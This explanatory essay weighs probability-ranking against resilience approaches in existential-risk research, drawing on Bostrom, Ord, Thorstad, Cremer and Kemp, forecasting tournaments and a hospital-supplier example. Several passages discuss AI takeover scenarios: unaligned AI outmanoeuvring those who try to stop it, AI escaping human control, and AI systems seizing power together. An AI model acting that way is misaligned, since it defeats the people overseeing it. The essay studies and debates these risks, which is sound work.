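# Should existential-risk research predict specific AI catastrophes or build general resilience?

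## What do the two sides think existential-risk research is for?

Existential-risk research studies events that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first tried to formalise the idea in 2002. The field developed mostly around Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with money from a few very rich donors.

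Existential-risk researchers agree that existential catastrophes deserve study but disagree about what that study should produce. One camp wants to rank catastrophes by how likely they are, how bad they would be, and how much one more researcher could lower the danger. The other camp doubts that anyone can supply such a ranking and would rather find and fix the weaknesses that turn a shock into a catastrophe. Many of its members have worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), though views there differ. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of the centre, defends taking existential risk from AI seriously against critics who dismiss it.

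Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Such a loss could occur if humanity survives but stagnates permanently, or if it becomes immensely capable and then squanders that capability. The paper's benchmark is "technological maturity", roughly the most productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only outcomes in which nobody is left. A global catastrophic risk threatens harm worldwide, and authors often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, from which recovery may be possible.

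People often confuse these terms. Journalists have reported the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe this century as an estimate of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both people who worry about AI and sceptics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without clearly distinguishing them, and proposes keeping "existential" for extinction alone. Bostrom's wider sense matters here because much of the dispute is over its second half, the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

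### Probability times stakes

The case for ranking starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit saw a bigger gap between the last two than between the first two, because only extinction would end human history, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Most people see the bigger gap between the first two.

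Bostrom turned this into arithmetic. Suppose a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for those billion years. That gives 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. Now suppose some project lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8. Expected value is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes, so the project is worth

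10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

That is a hundred million lives from a change far too small for anyone to measure, and it is his conservative figure. If humanity spreads through space and future minds run on computers, he gets at least 10^52 lives. Even with a 1 per cent chance that this figure is right, he concludes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs actually multiply out to ten billion times more than that. The slip makes no difference to his argument, which is itself a reason to be wary of numbers this size.)

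He draws from this a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Greaves is more cautious in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, arguing that anything that lowers the probability of such a catastrophe even slightly could plausibly have very high expected value.

A funder would then list the hazards, estimate how likely each is and how far work could reduce it, and pay for the work that ranks highest. Natural hazards rank below new technologies because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom admits that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for the risks from new technologies, but he denies that this makes them negligible. He compares the situation to a cave that is unsafe to enter because nobody can tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

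### *Democratising Risk* and the replies to it

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of CSER criticised this programme in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They called it the techno-utopian approach and traced it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming, or giving way to, greatly enhanced successors. Total utilitarians seek the largest sum of well-being, regardless of who enjoys it or when. Strong longtermists believe that in many choices the effects on the far future matter most. Cremer and Kemp repeated the argument in a 2024 book chapter.

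They point out that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, of which total utilitarianism is one variety. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men. A definition based on such beliefs also gives strange results, since it counts both extinction by nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's text supports this reading, as he calls permanent stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction.

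Cremer and Kemp concede that how representative a view is has no bearing on its truth, so the complaint doesn't make anyone's risk estimate wrong. The chance that an engineered virus kills everyone is the same whether a utilitarian or a Catholic estimates it. But values determine which outcomes count as catastrophes, how heavily to weigh them, and what dangers are worth running to avoid them. The complaint is therefore a serious objection to a ranking that includes stagnation, but carries very little weight against a stated probability of extinction.

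Two further points might affect the probability estimates themselves. First, Cremer and Kemp cite work by Hong and Page in which diverse groups outperform groups of more able but similar people. But that result concerns problem-solvers who can recognise a better answer once one of them finds it, and nobody can do that with the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Second, Cremer reported that senior scholars had warned her and Kemp privately that criticising leading figures could lose researchers their funding. She wrote this in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement whose donors fund much of the field. Several funders replied under the post that they would not withdraw funding for that reason. If researchers do adjust their views to suit donors, their estimates could be skewed too, though Cremer's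 account concerns criticism, not forecasts.

Defenders also answer that people can care about existential risk without holding the three beliefs. Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Bostrom mentions loyalty to a shared human project, a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us, and the likely verdict of informed democratic deliberation. Cremer and Kemp reply that these reasons explain concern about extinction but do not show that nearly all value lies in the far future.

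They are right about that, and a forum commenter's example shows how much it matters. The commenter imagined someone who wants eight billion ordinary humans to live happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and who values future people at 1 per cent of present ones. The commenter thought this person would make much the same decisions as a techno-utopian. That future contains about 10^13 lives of eighty years, which the discount reduces to 10^11. Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in extinction risk is then worth a thousand lives instead of a hundred million. This person would still spend heavily to reduce a substantial risk of extinction, but would have no reason to prefer an imperceptible reduction to saving a million people today.

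Cremer and Kemp describe their target as an "ideal type", a composite that no single author need match. Bostrom in 2013 matches it fairly well, but he calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. He also recommends resilience and reserves against some smaller existential risks, though he ranks these measures below the capacity to handle larger risks later in the century. Ord matches it less well, since he would spend something on lesser catastrophes on the grounds that they make existential ones more likely. Cremer wrote on the forum that she and Kemp are both longtermists, "probs just not the techno utopian kind". She and Kemp say each objection applies only to publications that rely on the element it criticizes. That is fair, but readers then have to check whether an objection fits an author's work before applying it to that author.

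The charge of vagueness is the easiest to accept, because it is unclear how much potential humanity must lose, and how permanently, before the loss is existential. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and work out what its potential is afterwards, in a "Long Reflection". But nobody can tell which threats to that potential to remove without some idea of what it is. Cremer and Kemp would separate the science of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of what makes a future good, so that two teams could at least assess the same thing. One forum commenter doubted that this would settle much, since people disagree about the probabilities mainly because they expect the world to unfold differently. That may be so, but reporting extinction separately has no drawback.

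Their main methodological objection is to searching for a single hazard that kills everybody. A field that does this, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". They argue that it will favour AI over climate change, because speculation can fill in a complete story about AI, while data limit what can be said about climate change. They would instead ask how much a given process raises the overall chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. Answering this means considering vulnerability, exposure and the response to a danger as well as the hazard itself. Their example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The scheme looks harmless if judged only as a direct killer, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would arrive all at once.

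These proponents of resilience write, "We do not at all recommend that hazards should no longer be studied," but they distrust multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. If 10^52 lives are at stake, any far-fetched threat can demand action, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. They suggest a plausibility threshold below which researchers would ignore a risk. A commenter objected that the same rule might make voting irrational, because in most American states the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is below one in ten million. Defenders of work on AI risk usually say that the probability of an AI catastrophe is nowhere near that small. If they are right, Pascal's mugging is not a problem for AI, and the case for their work depends on the probability estimate.

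Cremer and Kemp also say the field is technologically determinist. In their view, researchers assume that dangerous inventions will come anyway, so they try to build protective ones first instead of asking whether to stop. They want moratoria considered, and they cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. This argument drew some of the sharpest replies. A commenter called Rubi complained that the paper ignored the case for influencing the order in which technologies are invented. Another doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a military advantage without the global governance that Cremer and Kemp also distrust. A third still thought advanced AI would be hard to stop, but gave less weight to the idea that it was inevitable after reading the paper. Weather weapons were a fairly easy case because, unlike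 AI, they had little commercial demand.

Measures against a risk can do harm of their own, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. They fear above all that talk of extinction will license emergency powers. Nuclear weapons gave the American president sole authority to launch them, and one study of natural disasters found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions. They see this danger in Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019. He argued that if some future technology destroys civilisation by default, only ubiquitous surveillance, preventive policing and effective global governance might prevent it. Forum commenters objected that Bostrom offers this as a hypothesis and discusses the danger of despotism at length. Cremer answered that what counts is how readers receive the paper, and that Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications.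 Cremer and Kemp's paper does wrongly omit his "if" in one place, but an official looking for a pretext could omit it just as easily. Their argument is weaker on evidence, because their cases of actual abuse come from nuclear strategy and counter-terrorism rather than existential-risk research.

As a remedy, they propose that researchers put their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risks, for deliberation, and that the field recruit more widely. Rubi asked how people not yet born could take part. Another commenter could not tell what "democratising research" would involve, since presumably nobody wants random juries doing the science. Citizens' assemblies on climate have backed sweeping measures, which suggests that the public can take large risks seriously. Bostrom also expected informed majorities to do so, so the two sides agree on this.

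The philosopher Émile Torres, who worked with Kemp on an early draft of *Democratising Risk*, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make a harsher critique. They group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, trace them to eugenics, and blame them for the race to build human-level AI. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* replies that philosophers argue both sides of repugnant questions to test their principles, and mostly ignore the results in daily life. It concedes that effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, and that there is danger in doing so. The movements' origins have no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

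### What is one safer century worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the utilitarian premises and attacks the stakes instead. In *High risk, low reward* he starts from a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

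At a risk of 20 per cent per century, that is only four centuries' worth.

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later centuries alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v/r: this century, plus all later ones weighted by the chance of reaching them. Multiply the two and r cancels:

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, where v is the value of one century. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v. Both gains are worth 0.5v, or half a century. So pessimism about risk seems to make the work more urgent, but it also lowers the value of the future that the work protects.

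If each century is worth ten billion lives and existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century, Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in that risk saves an expected 10^-8 × 5 × 10^10 = 500 lives. He got a hundred million by assuming that humanity would last a billion years if it survived now.

Assuming that later centuries grow in value raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might hope. If value grows linearly, cutting one century's 20 per cent risk by 10 per cent is worth only 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. Even cutting every century's risk by 10 per cent is worth only five-ninths of v.

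The best reply is that risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", after which it learns to manage its technology and the danger drops. Thorstad also works through this case. The table gives the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, assuming that risk is 20 per cent per century until the perils end.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
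|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. An expected future of Bostrom's full billion years would require the later risk to fall to around one in ten million per century.

Ord hopes that existential risk will fall far enough because humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already hold at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting all countries would multiply the constituency for safety at most twentyfold, and the argument needs far more than that. In the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, richer societies spend more on safety until risk heads towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments available, but in the model consumption drives the risk, while pessimists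 blame technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, which real ones do not. Thorstad leaves open the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. He says this question is too large for his paper, though it matters most for anyone who ranks AI as the greatest risk.

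*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post answering Thorstad, also argues from uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years would be overconfident. Anyone who gives a safe future even a 1 per cent chance gets most of their expected value from that 1 per cent. This is a good answer to someone certain that risk is constant, but unless Beckstead is right that the probability is not small, it again relies on multiplying a guess by an astronomical number.

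Thorstad's result leaves plenty of reason to work on preventing extinction. A project that removed a thousandth of this century's risk would be worth fv, or ten million lives on the figures above. Someone who cares only about the people of this century would value the same project at frv, or two million lives if the risk is 20 per cent. That argument doesn't depend on space colonies or utilitarianism, and Cremer and Kemp could accept it. But r no longer cancels, so if the true risk is a thousandth of the estimate, the benefit is also a thousandth of what was estimated. This matters for AI, which many longtermists name as this century's largest existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about how likely an AI catastrophe is may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

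## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to act on?

The best-known estimates of existential risk come from Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Ord estimated the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals at odds with humanity's, at one in ten, more than half of the total. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each.

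These figures are Ord's overall judgement, not the output of a model, and he writes that they rest on more than the arguments in the book. For AI he cites a survey in which researchers gave, on average, even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. If such machines have about an even chance of arriving this century, his overall estimate of one in ten implies a one-in-five chance of catastrophe once they exist. Ord admits in a footnote that the survey is a shaky starting point. Researchers who were asked a slightly different question, about all occupations instead of all tasks, put the date for even odds at 2138.

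The estimates already allow for humanity's response. Ord's figures are lower because he expects people to take the risks more seriously over time. Such estimates suit a reader who wants to know what will probably happen, but funders need to know how much worse things would be without the work they might fund. If everyone were confident that safety research would succeed, the estimate would be close to zero even though the research would still be essential.

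Ord defends his figures by saying that only the order of magnitude matters, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI that means a range of roughly 3 to 30 per cent, which still looks narrow. One critic of the book split the AI risk into four steps: someone builds AI that outperforms people, it gains the power to take over, it has a reason to, and the result is extinction or permanent domination. He got 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05 per cent, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. A commenter put different numbers into the same steps and got about 1 per cent, then got 8 per cent after merging the two middle steps on the grounds that many AI systems might seize power together. The critic warned that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, but giving a number for each step does let readers see which one they dispute.

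In *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture from February 2024, Ord looked at how the risks had changed since his book. The book had concentrated on an AI agent that pursues a goal and outmanoeuvres anyone who tries to stop it. That fitted the leading systems of the time, which learned to win games against opponents. Ord said the scenario "doesn't directly apply" to language models, because they learn from human writing and are not inherently agents, and he called this a big deal. He also expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models, and by 2026 such agents were in wide use.

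So the scenario became outdated and then partly relevant again, with systems that are trained on a great deal of text about human values but may or may not be guided by them. Ord gave no new figures in 2024, but he said that none of his old ones had changed much and that the changes in AI risk were mixed. An estimate rounded to the nearest factor of ten can stay the same despite a lot of new evidence, so it cannot show whether the danger rose or fell from one year to the next.

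### Other ways to get a number

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. It sorted the methods into ten types, from extrapolating past disasters to running prediction markets, and rated each for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. Every method scored low on at least one of these criteria. Every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

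Estimates can still differ widely when better data are available. The review describes two groups that estimated the chance that laboratory work on modified flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that biosecurity then fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues wanted the field to use more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates, read each other's anonymized reasons, and then revise their estimates. They also thought researchers were hiding their uncertainty and reasoning for fear of looking less credible.

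Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a reply that splits the probability in two:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(initial event) × P(the event proves severe enough).

For AI, the first term might be the chance that a system escapes human control, and the second the chance that civilisation does not recover. Two people who both estimate 1 per cent may disagree completely about the terms, because one expects frequent escapes that people contain and the other expects a rare escape that nobody can contain. Baum also found that methods that give better results take more work, and he argued that decisions only sometimes need a probability. Beard and colleagues accepted this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but maintained that the field could easily improve both quality and ease.

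### The 2022 tournament and its later scores

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, soon ran a large structured exercise of this general kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the 169 forecasters were experts on particular risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate over four months. Because the institute could not reward a correct prediction of extinction, it paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately guessing what other participants would predict.

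The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that months of paid debate changed few minds. The format may be partly responsible, since participants commenting on the announcement said they had debated in slow comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the estimates seem to reflect a general outlook on the world more than separate findings about each hazard.

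Who took part also matters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and half the experts dropped out. Most worrying, in a companion survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording affected the tournament's participants much less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested the effect of wording on those participants.

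By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
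| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but greatly overestimated progress in cheap green hydrogen and in machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

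The people who did best on these questions did not agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, none of them statistically significant. A superforecaster whose estimate of 0.38 per cent depended on slow AI progress now has a reason to raise it, but the scores do not show by how much. The next results, due in 2030, may not help either. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so they mostly expected the same near future and disagreed about what comes after it.

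### Is there anything to estimate from?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

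Past cases are useful for estimating the probability of a new event when the event resembles them. A car insurer's estimate might change by a fifth depending on which group of drivers it compares a customer with, but the insurer can tolerate that difference. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these is much evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can also support an estimate. Physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts together give the frequency of large ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.

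That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to show that one hypothetical forecaster is better than another. Both predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The better one always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that they never go below 1 per cent.

Call the floor ε, so ε = 0.01. The two differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, penalises the second forecaster on those events by an amount of order ε. Averaged over all events, the gap is of order ε², or one ten-thousandth. Luck makes an average over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N). For the gap to stand out from the luck, N must be of order

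1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ forecasts.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With this score, the average gap is even smaller, of order ε³, so N rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion when ε = 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

That conclusion is too strong. In their example the two forecasters predict different events, so most of the luck comes from which questions each one answers. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough to tell them apart under either scoring rule. Only about 1,000 of those forecasts would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent. The second forecaster would expect about ten of these events to happen, and about five would.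 An organisation with enough time could run that test. But nobody could find a thousand events that resemble an AI takeover to include in it, so the test would measure skill at predicting other things, which makes the objection about reference classes the main one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. The survey population does seem to matter. The Epoch AI review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and its publisher's social media posts, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden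 of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a fair rule for legislators, but it has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high. The scores that the institute published a year later also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters, if anyone, over AI experts.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers are clearer than words. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Her example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While commentators contradicted each other, the Metaculus community's probability rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and the invasion came on 24 February. This supports forecasting wars a few weeks ahead, when troops are visibly massing, but gives little support to a forecast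 of extinction by 2100. Her better point is that numbers show where people disagree. If one person expects an AI-enabled cyberattack to shut down the power grid and another gives it a 1 per cent chance, then if the attack happens, it should change the second person's mind far more than the first's.

A reader of the essay raised a simpler objection, that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a policy would raise or lower it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

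### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because these come true or fail often enough to build a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects both kinds of forecast from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Readers have to check what each question asked. After comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected a report that had presented panellists' guesses about each other's future opinions as probabilities of the events themselves.

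AI has already nearly reached one of the panel's year-end capability forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in April and May that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. The same experts gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this roughly as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all their non-physical work at a comparable cost. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050.

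Other forecasters expect something similar much sooner. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, followed by an arms race and signs of misalignment. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later expected this to take longer, and even the author with the shortest timeline gave only even odds of AI replacing the best human AI researchers before 2029. In November 2026, the group shortened its forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

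How much should a revision like that change anyone's estimate of catastrophe? The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a way to work it out. In May and June the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. The median expert gave these cumulative probabilities:

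| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If someone accepts the last column and, for simplicity, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, their estimate depends on how likely they think rapid progress is. At a 20 per cent chance, the risk by 2100 is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent. At an 80 per cent chance, it is 8.4 per cent. News about capabilities can therefore more than double the estimate. But such news cannot be used to test the 10 per cent figure for rapid progress, which depends on whether people could control such systems and survive their failures. The panellists disagreed about this, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything on this scale happened.

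Whether estimates this rough are good enough depends on the decision, as Baum argued. Suppose a research programme costs as much as saving 1,000 lives by other means, and would remove a thousandth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people now alive. It breaks even when

risk × 0.001 × 8 billion = 1,000,

which is a risk of 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000. The superforecasters' median for extinction is thirty times higher than that, and the AI experts' is 240 times higher. Now suppose that halting AI development would halve the risk but cost the equivalent of 100 million lives in delayed medicine and lost growth. That breaks even at 2.5 per cent, which lies between the two medians, so the tournament cannot settle it.

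The costs and benefits in both cases are invented, and the effect of a research programme may be harder to estimate than the risk. Still, the cheaper project would be worth funding even for someone who deeply doubts the forecasts. A person who gives the superforecasters' median only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, would estimate the overall risk at 0.038 per cent, three times the project's break-even point.

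## How do resilience researchers study risk, and can resilience be measured?

Resilience researchers take their account of risk from the study of floods, droughts and earthquakes. The hazard is the event that could do harm, exposure is the people and systems in its way, and vulnerability is the weaknesses that let the hazard harm them. Two earthquakes in early 2010 show why specialists separate the three. One of magnitude 7.0 in Haiti killed more than 100,000 people. Six weeks later, one of magnitude 8.8 in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 500. Exposure was greater in Haiti because the earthquake struck closer to a capital city, so violent shaking reached more people. Vulnerability was greater too, because Haiti had almost no building codes, while Chile enforced strict ones. A forecaster who predicted both magnitudes perfectly but knew nothing else would have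 expected more deaths in Chile.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, long analysed risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In its latest full assessment, it added a fourth component, the response to the risk, because measures such as sea walls or biofuel plantations can fail or do damage themselves. Cremer and Kemp asked existential-risk researchers to adopt the same four components.

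### Two hundred hospitals and one AI supplier

Suppose 200 hospitals all use one company's AI model to sort emergency patients, check prescriptions and allocate beds. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, distinguishes failures of the AI that infrastructure operators install from attacks on infrastructure by people using AI. In this example, the hazard could be an outage, a faulty update, a cyberattack or a model that gives wrong answers without any obvious fault. The last of these has already happened in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases on real wards and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

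Hospitals that share a supplier can all lose service at once. Suppose any supplier has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. If each of the 200 hospitals had its own supplier and the failures were independent, about four hospitals a year would lose service, and the chance of twenty or more losing it in the same year would be below one in ten million. With one shared supplier, the average would still be four a year, but all 200 would lose service together about once in fifty years. Neighbouring hospitals can take the patients when four lose service, but not when all 200 do. Something close to this happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals in several countries cancelled appointments.

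How much harm follows depends on vulnerability, which here means whether the hospitals have kept paper procedures, whether staff still know how to use them, and whether a second supplier is on contract. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect vulnerability to increase as AI displaces workers, because fewer people will be left who could step in. They also note that power grids increasingly rely on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power, so a failure in either can worsen a failure in the other.

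The response can also do damage. All 200 hospitals might switch to the same second supplier in the same hour and overload it, or a regulator might order the model shut down everywhere even though only its prescription checks were faulty.

Deciding how much to spend on resilience still requires estimating probabilities. If a backup costs $20 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of harm when the supplier fails, it pays for itself once the chance of failure exceeds 1 per cent a year. But the hospitals only need to estimate the overall chance that the supplier will fail, because the same backup helps against an outage, a cyberattack or a bankruptcy. Computer systems also fail often enough to provide past cases to study, while there are none for an AI takeover.

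### Vulnerability, spread and recovery

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen, applied this way of thinking to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that the field had concentrated on hazards spectacular enough to kill everyone directly, but that ordinary weaknesses in a society's technology, laws and institutions could also ruin it by making a survivable shock fatal. Their taxonomy therefore covers vulnerabilities and exposures as well as hazards. This allows for more remedies, since a government that cannot prevent a volcanic eruption can still change how its food supply works.

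In the same year, Shahar Avin and colleagues, most of them at CSER, published *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, which sorts each scenario by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. This shows what different hazards have in common. An asteroid strike, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all dim the sun and ruin harvests, so work on growing food without much sunlight helps with all of them. In the hospital case, the critical system is health care and the damage spreads through the supplier's network. Containment fails because each hospital saves money by skipping a backup that would also have protected its neighbours.

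Neither scheme shows which weakness to repair first, and Kemp's later work tries to supply evidence on that. *Climate Endgame* (2022), which he wrote with ten co-authors, called for research into how warming could cause mass deaths, how fragile societies are to shocks that cascade from one system to another, and how to combine the results in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) looks for patterns in 5,000 years of collapsed states and empires, and attributes much of their fragility to inequality. History provides many cases, but Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be different and worse, partly because people could once go back to farming and now depend on systems they cannot replace. Past collapses such as Rome's are therefore a doubtful reference class for a modern one, for the same sort of reason that extinct animals are a doubtful one for AI.

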